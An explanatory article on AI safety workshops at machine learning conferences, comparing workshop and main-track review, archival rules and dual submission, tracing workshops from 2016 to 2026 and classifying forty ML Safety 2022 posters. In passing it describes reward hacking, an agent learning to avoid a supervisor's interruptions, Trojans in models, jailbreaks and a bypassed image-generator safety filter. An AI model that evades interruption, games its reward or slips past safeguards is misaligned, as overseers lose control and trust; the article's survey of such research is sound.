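# Safety workshops at machine learning conferences and main-track acceptance

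## What is a workshop paper, and how does it differ from a main-track paper?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The three best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main track, whose papers go through full review and, if accepted, appear in the conference's official proceedings. Each also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject run by independent organisers alongside the conference. Each workshop's organisers review its submissions, and a workshop paper is one they have accepted. Most workshop papers do not appear in any proceedings.

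Since the 2010s, researchers have presented much of their AI safety work at such workshops. This raises the question of whether workshop acceptance replaced main-track acceptance for this work, or only preceded or supplemented it.

The organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 divided the field into four areas. Robustness means designing systems that keep working when an adversary tries to make them fail. Monitoring means detecting undesirable behaviour and unexpected functions in a model, including Trojans, which are hidden flaws that make a model suddenly behave differently under particular conditions. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning to address wider risks in how people handle and deploy AI, for example through cyberdefence or tools that help people form accurate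 beliefs.

### The main track

Authors submit papers to the NeurIPS main track anonymously. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) allows nine pages of text and figures, plus references and appendices, and requires authors to label their contribution. NeurIPS expects most to choose "general". The other labels are theory, use-inspired work, negative results, and "concept and feasibility", which means a risky idea with preliminary results. The main track therefore has a formal category for early-stage ideas, though NeurIPS tells authors who choose it to expect a high bar.

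At NeurIPS, several reviewers read the paper without knowing who wrote it. Each scores quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall verdict from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, reads the reviews and tells the authors which points could still change the decision. The authors then answer each review in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but cannot revise the paper at this stage. The reviewers can ask the authors further questions, then discuss the paper privately with the area chair. The area chair discusses the decisions with a senior area chair, who discusses them with the program chairs. If the paper is accepted, NeurIPS publishes its reviews, and the authors get a tenth page and must revise the paper in response to the criticism.

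The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52 per cent), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The review involved 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. The program chairs wrote that growth makes the process noisier, because they may have to rely on less experienced people and because even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. They also wrote that lack of space at the venue had played a negligible role, so a main-track rejection is a judgement on the paper, though an imprecise one.

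ICML works much the same way, but with eight pages instead of nine, and it publishes accepted main-track papers in the series *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. A policy introduced in 2026 lets authors publish an accepted paper in the proceedings without presenting a poster or talk at the conference.

### The workshops

A workshop needs the conference's approval before it can accept papers. Groups of researchers submit proposals, and the conference's workshop chairs choose among them. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chairs received 106 proposals and accepted 63, with 48 planned in person and 15 online. The ML Safety workshop was one of the online ones. NeurIPS 2025 also had 63 workshops, 55 in San Diego and 8 in Mexico City, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025).

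By 2026, the number of proposals had jumped to 477, of which 454 were valid. NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*). That is over 50 per cent more workshops than in 2022, but the acceptance rate for proposals has fallen from about 59 per cent to about 22 per cent.

That 22 per cent is close to the main track's acceptance rate, but it applies to workshop proposals, which the chairs judge before the organisers have received any papers. At least two reviewers assessed each 2026 proposal on its suitability for NeurIPS, potential impact, originality, organisers, speakers and logistics, and the chairs also tried to balance research areas. Acceptance therefore reflects the chairs' judgement of the proposal's subject and team, not of the papers the workshop later accepts.

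The competition also affects what kind of safety workshop can exist. In its call for 2026 workshops, ICML gives "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too broad to make a proposal stand out, and recommends something like uncertainty under distribution shift (a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on). ICML adds that a workshop in its first or second edition has a better chance than a long-running one. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) treats membership of a series as neither a help nor a hindrance, so no safety workshop can count on returning the next year at either conference.

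Once a conference accepts a workshop, the workshop's organisers run their own small review process. Zamzmi and colleagues want enough reviewers for each paper to receive three reviews, with nobody reading more than three papers. They suggest 29 August as the deadline for papers and require decisions by 29 September. The main track takes far longer. NeurIPS set 6 May 2026 as the deadline for full papers and 24 September for decisions, about twenty weeks later. The workshop guidance doesn't include a rebuttal period, and a month leaves little time for one.

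Length does not reliably distinguish workshop papers from main-track papers. AI-Native Academia (2026), a NeurIPS workshop on academic publishing, allows up to four pages in one track and up to nine in another, and the NeurIPS main track also has a nine-page limit. Combining Theory and Benchmarks, a workshop at ICML 2026, has limits of two, four and eight pages.

| | NeurIPS main track | NeurIPS workshop |
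|---|---|---|
| Page limit | Nine pages, and a tenth after acceptance | Each workshop sets its own, for example four or nine |
| Reviewers | Several, plus an area chair and a senior area chair | Three expected; the organisers decide |
| Acceptance rate | 24.52 per cent of papers (2025) | Differs from workshop to workshop |
| Rebuttal | Yes, in three phases | None required |
| Submission to decision (2026) | About twenty weeks | About one month |
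| Proceedings | Yes | No |

Outsiders can easily miss the distinction, since both kinds of paper carry the conference's name. The Korea Times' *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers at top global conference* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had accepted two papers from a telecommunications company, and mentioned only in its second paragraph that they were for a workshop on AI that runs on phones. Research institutes tend to be more careful. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026 and specified that 94 were in the main conference and 16 in workshops.

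### Archival status and dual submission

The last row of the table, archival status, matters most for an author's plans. A paper is archival if it counts as formally published, which means its authors cannot submit it elsewhere as new work. The Conference on Robot Learning's *instruction for authors* defines archival venues as journals and conferences with formally published proceedings, and expressly excludes non-archival workshops. Zamzmi and colleagues state that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and do not appear in proceedings. Organisers may still display accepted papers on OpenReview, the website the conferences and their workshops use to handle submissions.

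Dual submission means having the same paper under review at two venues at once. Main tracks forbid it between archival venues, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if its authors break the rule. However, the handbook states that "dual submissions to nonarchival workshops are permitted". ICML's call for papers similarly states that presentations at "workshops without published proceedings do not violate the dual-submission policy". The ICML exemption does not cover workshops that publish proceedings.

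NeurIPS instructs reviewers who recognise a submission from an earlier workshop not to mention the workshop paper, because doing so could reveal who the authors are. Formally, an earlier workshop acceptance doesn't count for or against a paper.

Moving a paper from a main track to a workshop is more restricted than the reverse. Zamzmi and colleagues write that NeurIPS workshops are not a venue for work already published at machine learning conferences, and that work from the main NeurIPS conference should not reappear in one. Individual organisers are more lenient about work published elsewhere. The *Submission instructions and review process* for the NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences allows submission of short versions of published papers, unless they come from the main NeurIPS conference. The *Call for Papers* for the AI for Science workshop at ICML 2026 invites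 both recent journal articles and work in progress.

### Three uses of a workshop

Under these rules, authors can use a workshop in different ways. Matthew Jagielski's *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, which answers a student's question, describes three. Most commonly, the workshop paper is a preliminary version: the authors want early comments, or an excuse to travel, and submit a fuller paper to a conference later. Sometimes the workshop is the last place where the authors formally present the work. And sometimes the authors shorten a paper they have already submitted to a conference, or had accepted there, and present it at a workshop to reach a particular community. Jagielski had privacy and security research in mind and gave no counts, so his ranking is one experienced author's impression.

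Suppose that a doctoral student has built a detector for Trojans in language models that works by reading the model's internal activity. The paper would suit the workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) lists a paper deadline of 8 May, decisions on 12 June and a meeting in Seoul on 10 or 11 July, and describes the workshop as non-archival and open to work at any stage. The calendar below combines those dates with the ones for the NeurIPS main track, and assumes that ICML keeps roughly the same timetable in 2027 as in 2026.

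| Date | Preliminary version | Final venue | Additional showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | | | The student submits the full paper to the NeurIPS main track |
| 8 May | The student submits a short paper on one small model | The student submits a short paper on one small model | The student submits a shortened copy of the full paper |
| 12 June | The workshop accepts it | The workshop accepts it | The workshop accepts it |
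| July | Poster in Seoul; visitors ask for tests on larger models | Poster in Seoul | Poster in Seoul |
| 24 September | The student is running the larger tests | The student has moved to another project | The NeurIPS main track accepts the full paper |
| December | | | The student presents the full paper at NeurIPS |
| January 2027 | The student submits the full paper to the ICML main track | | |
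| Proceedings | ICML 2027, if accepted | None | NeurIPS 2026 |

The workshop substitutes for the main track only in the middle column. In the other two, the student still submits the work for main-track review, and the workshop adds either criticism while there is time to act on it or an audience of specialists. The three cases look the same to a visitor at the July poster session and to anyone reading a workshop's list of accepted papers, so a long list of safety papers is no evidence of substitution until somebody has traced where the papers went next.

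Tracing workshop papers to their final venues is difficult because a paper meant to be preliminary can become the final version. If NeurIPS had rejected the full paper in September and the student had given up, the Seoul workshop would have become the final venue without anybody intending it. A full version can also take years to appear. Jagielski mentions a workshop paper of his own from 2020 whose full version was still not online when he wrote. Anyone who counts final venues too soon after a workshop will mistake some preliminary papers for final ones.

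The NeurIPS calendar makes such slips likely. Authors submit to its workshops around the end of August, while the main track is still deciding on their full papers, and main-track decisions come out five days before the deadline for workshop decisions. Zamzmi and colleagues advise authors not to present work at a NeurIPS workshop if the main track has accepted it, but authors can still present rejected work. The timetable therefore lets authors use a workshop as a fallback, even if its organisers did not intend that.

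A workshop can also be a paper's final venue for very different reasons. Jagielski's list includes a workshop good enough to aim for, repeated rejection by conferences, another group publishing the result first, and authors in industry deciding that a full paper is not worth their time. One of his own papers needed more experiments to interest a conference because of ChatGPT's release, and he and his co-authors left it as a workshop paper. Of these reasons, only repeated rejection suggests that main tracks would not accept the work.

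## Which workshops has safety research had, and what did each ask for?

Researchers have run workshops on AI safety at the main machine learning conferences since at least 2016. Some organisers studied how to keep future, more capable systems under human control. Others came from security, privacy and fairness research, and mostly studied harm that existing systems cause. For years these two groups largely held separate workshops, though several organisers tried to bring them together.

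### Reliable, aligned and safe (2016–2019)

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild first took place at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Its organisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang, Adrian Weller, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *CfP*, the workshop's call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) treated reliability as an engineering problem and asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked in the past will keep working on new and possibly hostile inputs. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. He asked for papers on robustness, on adaptation to large changes in a system's environment, and on monitoring, which meant giving people the tools to judge whether a large system still works and to intervene if it doesn't. He hinted at longer-term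 concerns only in his wish for AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run".

Steinhardt, Liang and Weller ran a second edition at NeurIPS (then NIPS) in Barcelona that December, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) added two topics. One was awareness, a system's ability to recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. The other was value learning, which meant working out what people want when their wishes are complicated and making sure that a system reflects its users' values. This brought alignment into the series, although the abstract on the conference's website, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists the other four topics but not value learning.

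The sponsors of the Barcelona workshop included the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER counted 29 papers there, and wrote that such workshops embed safety in the wider field and "provide a publication venue". It did not say whether it expected the papers to go on to a main track.

Smitha Milli joined Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Weller in organising the third edition, held at ICML on 11 August 2017. Weller's *CfP* (2017) extended the list of questions to reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, and to how real people, who may be careless or hostile, affect a system's guarantees. The organisers set an early deadline for authors who needed a decision in time to arrange travel, and a late one only 25 days before the workshop.

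Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan organised a NeurIPS workshop devoted solely to alignment, held on 9 December 2017. In NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that human agents often have incentives that conflict with the goals of those they work for, and that we should expect the same of artificial agents. They asked for papers on learning complex rewards from human preferences, on engineering reliable systems, and on coping with limited rationality and incomplete information in both AI systems and their users.

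In the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote that her impression from that conference was that near-term safety had become mainstream and long-term safety was slowly following. In May 2019 she co-organised SafeML at ICLR in New Orleans, and one of the workshop's main goals was to bring the near-term and long-term safety communities together. According to her *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), this was the first year ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics.

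The organisers tried to join the communities through the way they divided up the subject. In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* they set out three areas:

- Specification means defining what a system is for. It covered reward hacking and side effects, but also fairness, since a system can pick up historical prejudice from its data.
- Robustness means designing a system to withstand disturbances. It covered worst-case performance, formal verification and safe exploration, which means learning by trial without ever failing catastrophically.
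- Assurance means monitoring and controlling a system. It covered interpretability and privacy, and also interruptibility, the problem that an agent may learn to avoid a human supervisor's interruptions if they reduce its reward.

Researchers from both communities took part. The website of SafeML (2019) lists what appear to be its reviewers, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, and Solon Barocas, who worked on fairness. About 100 people attended. Only five of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety. Krakovna also reported the panels' warning that similar-looking problems in the two communities may not share solutions, because a fix for a near-term problem may not be general enough to help with value alignment.

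### SafeAI and its published proceedings

SafeAI started in the same year at AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which covers AI in general, not only machine learning. Huáscar Espinoza, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Xiaowei Huang, José Hernández-Orallo and Mauricio Castillo-Effen organised the first edition, held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. Castillo-Effen worked for Lockheed Martin, the arms and aerospace company, and the call emphasised safety engineering more than those at ICML or NeurIPS did. SafeAI (2018) listed certification, safety standards and experience with safety-critical systems in fields such as health, cars and robotics. It also listed reward hacking, corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

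SafeAI differed from the other workshops mainly in that it published its accepted papers as a proceedings volume. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) came out a week before the workshop met, as a numbered volume of CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reported 22 papers and described the workshop as a publication venue for safety research.

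It is not entirely clear whether publication in CEUR-WS made a SafeAI paper archival. The call for the workshop's 2020 edition (SafeAI, 2019) described CEUR-WS as archival only "in the sense that a paper cannot be removed once it's published", and compared it to a preprint server. But CEUR-WS volumes are formally published proceedings, and ICML, for one, exempts earlier workshop papers from its dual-submission rule only if the workshop had no such proceedings. Authors who hoped to reach a main track therefore had a reason to stay out of the volume, and the organisers let them present an accepted paper without publishing it there.

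The same call contains the most open invitation to use a safety workshop as a fallback. The organisers wrote that they were happy to receive papers that AAAI had not accepted, and that authors could attach AAAI's reviews. They also planned a special issue of a journal, so a paper that the main track had turned down might still appear in an archival venue.

By 2022 SafeAI had nine organisers, including Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and John McDermid of the University of York. The workshop met online on 28 February and 1 March. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), the organisers asked the audience to temper their criticism, because the workshop brought together so many perspectives that any paper would probably have missed an issue somebody considered important.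 In July, AISafety (2022), a workshop with many of the same topics, took place in Vienna at IJCAI, another general AI conference. Its organisers invited full papers of six to eight pages and position papers of four to six.

### Two workshops on one day in 2022

The ML Safety workshop took place online at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022. Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organised it. Steinhardt had helped run all three editions of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and the 2017 alignment workshop, and Krakovna had helped run SafeML. Song came from security research and had co-organised ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* in May 2021.

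NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* called for work on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The 2016 Barcelona call had included the first three, with value learning in place of alignment. Systemic safety was new and concerned the people and institutions that handle AI, with cyberattacks, cooperation and better decisions by public servants as examples. The seven-hour programme had six invited talks, two 45-minute poster sessions and a panel. The talks included Sharon Li's on distribution shift, a standard machine learning problem, and Sam Bowman's "What's the deal with AI safety?", whose title suggests that the audience included newcomers.

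The organisers announced the workshop as the first, to their knowledge, at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The earlier calls and abstracts largely support this claim. Steinhardt's calls of 2016, Weller's call of 2017 and the abstracts of the Aligned AI workshop and SafeML contain no discussion of existential risk. The term appears in the call for the Barcelona workshop only in the name of its sponsor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Given that sponsorship, and that two of the organisers at ICML were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some of the people involved probably cared about the subject without advertising it.

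SafeAI comes closest to a counterexample. Its 2019 call listed the safety of AGI as a topic, and the programme in *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019), a page on the computer science bibliography dblp, opens with an invited talk by Peter Eckersley on why "your AGI should not have a utility function". But a talk on the values of AGI may not have mentioned extinction, and AAAI is a general AI conference. The organisers' claim is therefore plausible as worded, but it does not imply that earlier workshops ignored advanced AI.

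The emphasis on existential risk was also easy to miss. On the conference's page, the organisers wrote of "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and did not use the term "existential risk". They used it in material for people already interested in safety. The ML Safety Newsletter (2022), for example, mentioned prizes for papers that discussed how they might reduce catastrophic or existential risk. A researcher who found the workshop through the NeurIPS programme could have submitted an ordinary robustness paper by the 30 September deadline without noticing what set the workshop apart.

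Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) met online at NeurIPS on the same day as the ML Safety workshop. Huan Zhang, Linyi Li, Chaowei Xiao, Zico Kolter, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li organised it, according to NeurIPS's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*. Bo Li also gave an invited talk at the ML Safety workshop. Both workshops covered robustness and interpretability, but the organisers of TSRML (2022) justified theirs by harms that existing systems had caused or could cause: discrimination against marginalised groups, leaked medical records, and unexplained errors in healthcare, education and law.

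TSRML's organisers called their workshop the "first attempt" at bridging the gap between the security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning communities. This claim to be first is weaker than the one about existential risk. SafeML had already put fairness, privacy and security on one programme in 2019. Xiao, Anandkumar and Bo Li had themselves co-organised ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* in July 2021, which covered bias as well as security and privacy attacks, and ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* in 2022. Conferences judge workshop proposals partly on originality, so organisers have a reason to present a follow-up workshop as the first of its kind.

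TSRML's call for papers set submission rules similar to those of other workshops. Authors could submit work that was under review elsewhere, and if TSRML accepted a paper, they could later submit it to any conference or journal that allowed this. The organisers did not accept papers already presented at the NeurIPS main conference or other machine learning conferences.

The security researchers seem to have thought of their workshops as a separate series. In 2023 the organisers of BANDS, an ICLR workshop on backdoor attacks (which plant hidden flaws in a model), listed eight related workshops held between 2017 and 2022. The list included TSRML and workshops on computer security and adversarial robustness. It omitted SafeML, SafeAI, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and the ML Safety workshop, even though the ML Safety organisers had invited papers on Trojans, another name for these flaws.

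### SoLaR and the fairness community (2023–2025)

The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop (SoLaR) was the most deliberate attempt to unite the two groups. It was first held at NeurIPS on 16 December 2023. Its twelve organisers included Usman Anwar, David Krueger, Samuel Bowman and Su Lin Blodgett. Krueger had co-organised the 2017 alignment workshop, and he and Bowman had both spoken at the ML Safety workshop. Blodgett was known for research on bias in language technology. In NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), the organisers named fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety as shared commitments, and invited philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers to submit.

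Among the speakers, Deborah Raji talked about evaluating harm in real settings, and Anton Korinek talked about economic disruption. Andy Zou presented attacks that get past a language model's safeguards, and Owain Evans asked whether language models can reason without writing out their steps.

A year later, NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) explicitly called for dialogue between the AI safety community and the FATE community (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), and between technical and policy researchers. Six of the twelve organisers were new, including Yejin Choi and Maarten Sap. The programme for 14 December included a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing AGI-like language models. The question suited the workshop's aim because people worried about present-day harm and people worried about loss of control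 can both answer no, for different reasons.

SoLaR handled the differences between disciplines by reviewing papers in two tracks with separate pools of reviewers. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory, and the sociotechnical track was for qualitative analysis, policy proposals and conceptual work. SoLaR's 2024 call for papers suggested the sociotechnical track for papers that would suit FAccT or AIES, two conferences on the social and ethical side of AI. Reviewers used to such work would thus assess a legal scholar's proposal for auditing language models, rather than reviewers looking for experiments. But separate reviewing prevented some of the mixing that the organisers wanted, because the communities met at the talks and posters without having to agree on what counts as good work.

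The organisers welcomed works in progress and position papers, and encouraged authors to add a statement of their work's social impact. Papers could be up to five pages long, not counting references, and could include appendices. At least two reviewers read each paper without knowing the authors' names, and the authors received the reviews. The organisers displayed accepted papers on the workshop's website but published no formal proceedings.

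The organisers also assumed that many papers would be submitted elsewhere. They allowed authors to submit papers that they were also sending to NeurIPS 2024 or ICLR 2025, and they accepted either conference's format. An author could therefore send much the same document to SoLaR and ICLR, apart from cuts for length. SoLaR did not accept scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue, but it allowed previously published non-scientific work, such as a law article, as long as the venue was not one of the main machine learning ones.

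In 2025 SoLaR moved to COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, and met in Montreal on 10 October. The rules hardly changed, except that the 2025 call now states explicitly that all papers are non-archival and names COLM and NeurIPS as the conferences to which authors could submit in parallel. SoLaR (2025) also redefined the sociotechnical track to include empirical work beyond the usual machine learning methods, such as studies with human participants. One of the invited speakers was David Duvenaud, who had co-organised the 2016 Barcelona workshop. He spoke about power-seeking by institutions and states after the arrival of AGI.

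### Broader titles and narrower subjects (2025–2026)

NeurIPS 2025 hosted a workshop with a similar purpose, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM), in Mexico City on 30 November. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Fourteen people organised the workshop, including Canyu Chen, Yue Huang and Manling Li, and its four advisers included Dawn Song and Yejin Choi. The abstract from NeurIPS (2025) lists bias, misinformation, privacy violations and environmental damage as examples of harm. ResponsibleFM (2025) also invited safety research on defences against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote on the safety and social impact of the most advanced models.

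The table compares the rules that organisers set for seven of these workshops.

| Workshop | Page limit | Reviewers see authors' names | Days from deadline to decision | Published proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2017 | Four | Yes | 14 or 15 | Not stated |
| SafeML, ICLR 2019 | Four recommended, eight at most | No | 21 | No |
| SafeAI, AAAI 2020 | Two to four for position papers, six to eight for full papers | Yes, unless authors remove them | 18 | Yes, with an opt-out |
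| TSRML, NeurIPS 2022 | Six recommended | No | 18 | No |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2024 | Five | No | 25 | No |
| SoLaR, COLM 2025 | Five | No | 27 | No |
| ResponsibleFM, NeurIPS 2025 | Nine | No | 4 | No |

SafeAI was the only one of these workshops to offer formal publication. The workshops differed far more in how closely reviewers could read the papers. ResponsibleFM allowed papers to be as long as those in the NeurIPS main track but gave reviewers only four days, from 3 to 7 November. SoLaR's papers were five pages long, and its reviewers had more than three weeks. Acceptance at the two workshops is therefore not equally strong evidence of a paper's quality, even though both appear on a CV as NeurIPS workshop papers.

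The number of workshops also grew. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild met twice in 2016. At least five workshops met in 2022: SafeAI at AAAI, Socially Responsible Machine Learning at ICLR, AISafety at IJCAI, and the two at NeurIPS. The titles changed from "reliable" and "aligned" to "safe", and then to "socially responsible" and "trustworthy". The later workshops covered a wider range of subjects, and alignment was one topic among many. Language models also became the usual object of study, whereas the 2016 and 2017 calls for papers had been about autonomous agents and vehicles.

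By 2026, narrower workshops had a better chance at ICML, which advised against subjects as broad as AI safety. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in Seoul that July fit this advice better because its organisers built it around a single way of studying neural networks. Such a workshop suits a paper on the inner workings of a model, but an essay on AI policy, which SoLaR would have sent to its sociotechnical reviewers, would have to be submitted elsewhere.

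## What kinds of work did the workshops take in?

The programme of the 2022 ML Safety workshop, published by NeurIPS, lists 133 posters, nearly all with abstracts. The organisers had advertised an emphasis on existential risk, but much of the list covered familiar topics in research on reliable machine learning. Thirty titles contain "adversarial" or a closely related word, and another 12 mention attacks or poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Only five titles contain "alignment", "misalignment" or "aligning", and only one abstract mentions existential risk by name.

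Title words indicate a paper's topic only roughly, since a paper on learning human preferences may never use the word "alignment". The papers can be classified more precisely by their abstracts.

### Forty papers from the ML Safety workshop

The table below covers the first forty posters in programme order, from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* to *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*. It lists one area and one kind of contribution for each paper, based on the main claim in its abstract.

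The table uses the organisers' four areas and adds a column for papers that fit none of them. Attacks and defences count as robustness, whatever system is attacked. Safe exploration also counts as robustness, as it did at SafeML. Systemic safety is slightly broader here than in the organisers' definition, and includes studies of how people manage machine learning systems.

The kinds of contribution follow these rules:

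- A new method or attack is an algorithm, defence or attack that the authors propose.
- Theory means that the main result is a proof, including a proof that something is impossible.
- A benchmark or evaluation tests existing systems or gives others the means to test them.
- A negative result is an experiment whose main finding is that an accepted technique works worse than people supposed.
- A human survey asks people for their views.
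- A conceptual argument defines or defends an idea without relying on a proof or an experiment.

| Kind of contribution | Robustness | Monitoring | Alignment | Systemic safety | None of the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method or attack | 14 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Theory | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Benchmark or evaluation | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Conceptual argument | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
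| Negative result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human survey | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

This is a convenience sample sorted by hand, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* counts as robustness because Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) bypassed an image generator's filter. But the filter is a monitoring device, and the most interesting finding was that it blocked sexual content but ignored violence and gore. Moving a few such papers would change the column totals by one or two but leave the overall pattern the same.

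The order of the programme matters more. Adversaries, attacks, poisoning or out-of-distribution data (data unlike what the model learned from) are mentioned in 10 of the first 40 titles (25 per cent) and 39 of the other 93 (42 per cent), so the table probably understates how much of the workshop dealt with these subjects.

The areas differ in both the number and type of papers. Of the 26 papers on robustness and monitoring, 20 present a new method or attack, but only one of the eight alignment papers does. The other seven alignment papers are three theory papers, two conceptual arguments, a survey and a benchmark.

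An alignment paper can still have a form that any main-track reviewer would recognise. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and a common assumption is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate (2022) challenged this assumption by proving that no reward function of the usual kind can express three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the agent should avoid risk. This matters for alignment because a designer cannot use a reward function to specify what people want if reward functions cannot express it. But the results are theorems about a standard model, which a reviewer can check without caring about AI safety.

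### Subjects that main tracks already published

Adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution detection and safe reinforcement learning were established research subjects by 2022, and main tracks had published work on all three. At least 14 of the forty papers are on these subjects: 11 on adversarial robustness, two on detecting or handling out-of-distribution data, and one on safe reinforcement learning. One of the 11 also deals with safe reinforcement learning. The 11 include only papers on attacks that alter a model's inputs or training data, or on defences against those attacks. A broader definition of adversarial robustness would add the paper on the Stable Diffusion filter and a few others.

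Work on adversarial robustness usually compares a new attack or defence with an older one. Oonishi, Nakai and Suzuki (2022) studied adversarial patches, patterns that make an object detector miss an object, and placed theirs beside the object rather than on it. Two of their patches lowered the average probability the detector gave to an object's presence to 12.81 per cent, compared with 50.95 per cent for an earlier single patch. The result is useful to anyone building camera systems for cars and does not depend on assumptions about future AI.

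The out-of-distribution papers are similar. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2022) proposed a detector called HEAT and compared it with a strong existing method on standard image datasets. Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to do more than flag unfamiliar inputs, so they had it give less specific answers as inputs became more ambiguous. Given an unknown breed of dog, such a model might answer "dog", or only "animal".

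In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must earn as much reward as it can without breaking a safety constraint. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied what happens if an attacker tampers with what the agent observes. They found that attacks designed to maximise the agent's reward work well at causing constraint violations, as do attacks that also aim for violations directly. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed and must keep away from pedestrians. If false sensor readings make it pass too close to them to save time, it breaks the constraint and still earns plenty of reward, so an operator who watches only the reward won't notice the violation.

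Four papers fit none of the organisers' areas. They dealt with image recognition when some categories have few examples, the estimation of treatment effects, decision problems in which feedback costs money, and a puzzle in Bayesian statistics. A link to safety could be argued for them. For instance, the paper on treatment effects mentions auditing language models as one application, and the one on costly feedback mentions content moderation. But these are ordinary machine learning papers, and their presence suggests that the reviewers did not apply the workshop's theme strictly.

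Some papers took a familiar form but had results that mattered to people worried about advanced AI. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won over 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and over half when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early, when the score favoured the opponent. Human amateurs beat the same opponent easily. The method is an adversarial attack, like many others, but the result is evidence that a system can outplay nearly all people and still fail in ways that no competent player would.

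### Papers without an obvious place in a main track

The forty papers include a survey of moral attitudes, a definition of deception, a model of disagreement between groups of agents, and a safety analysis of a prescription-monitoring system. These four don't rest on a method, a theorem or an experiment on a model. Nor do at least six papers later in the programme, which makes at least ten out of 133. No rule excluded such papers from a main track, but main-track reviewers mostly assess algorithms, proofs and measurements.

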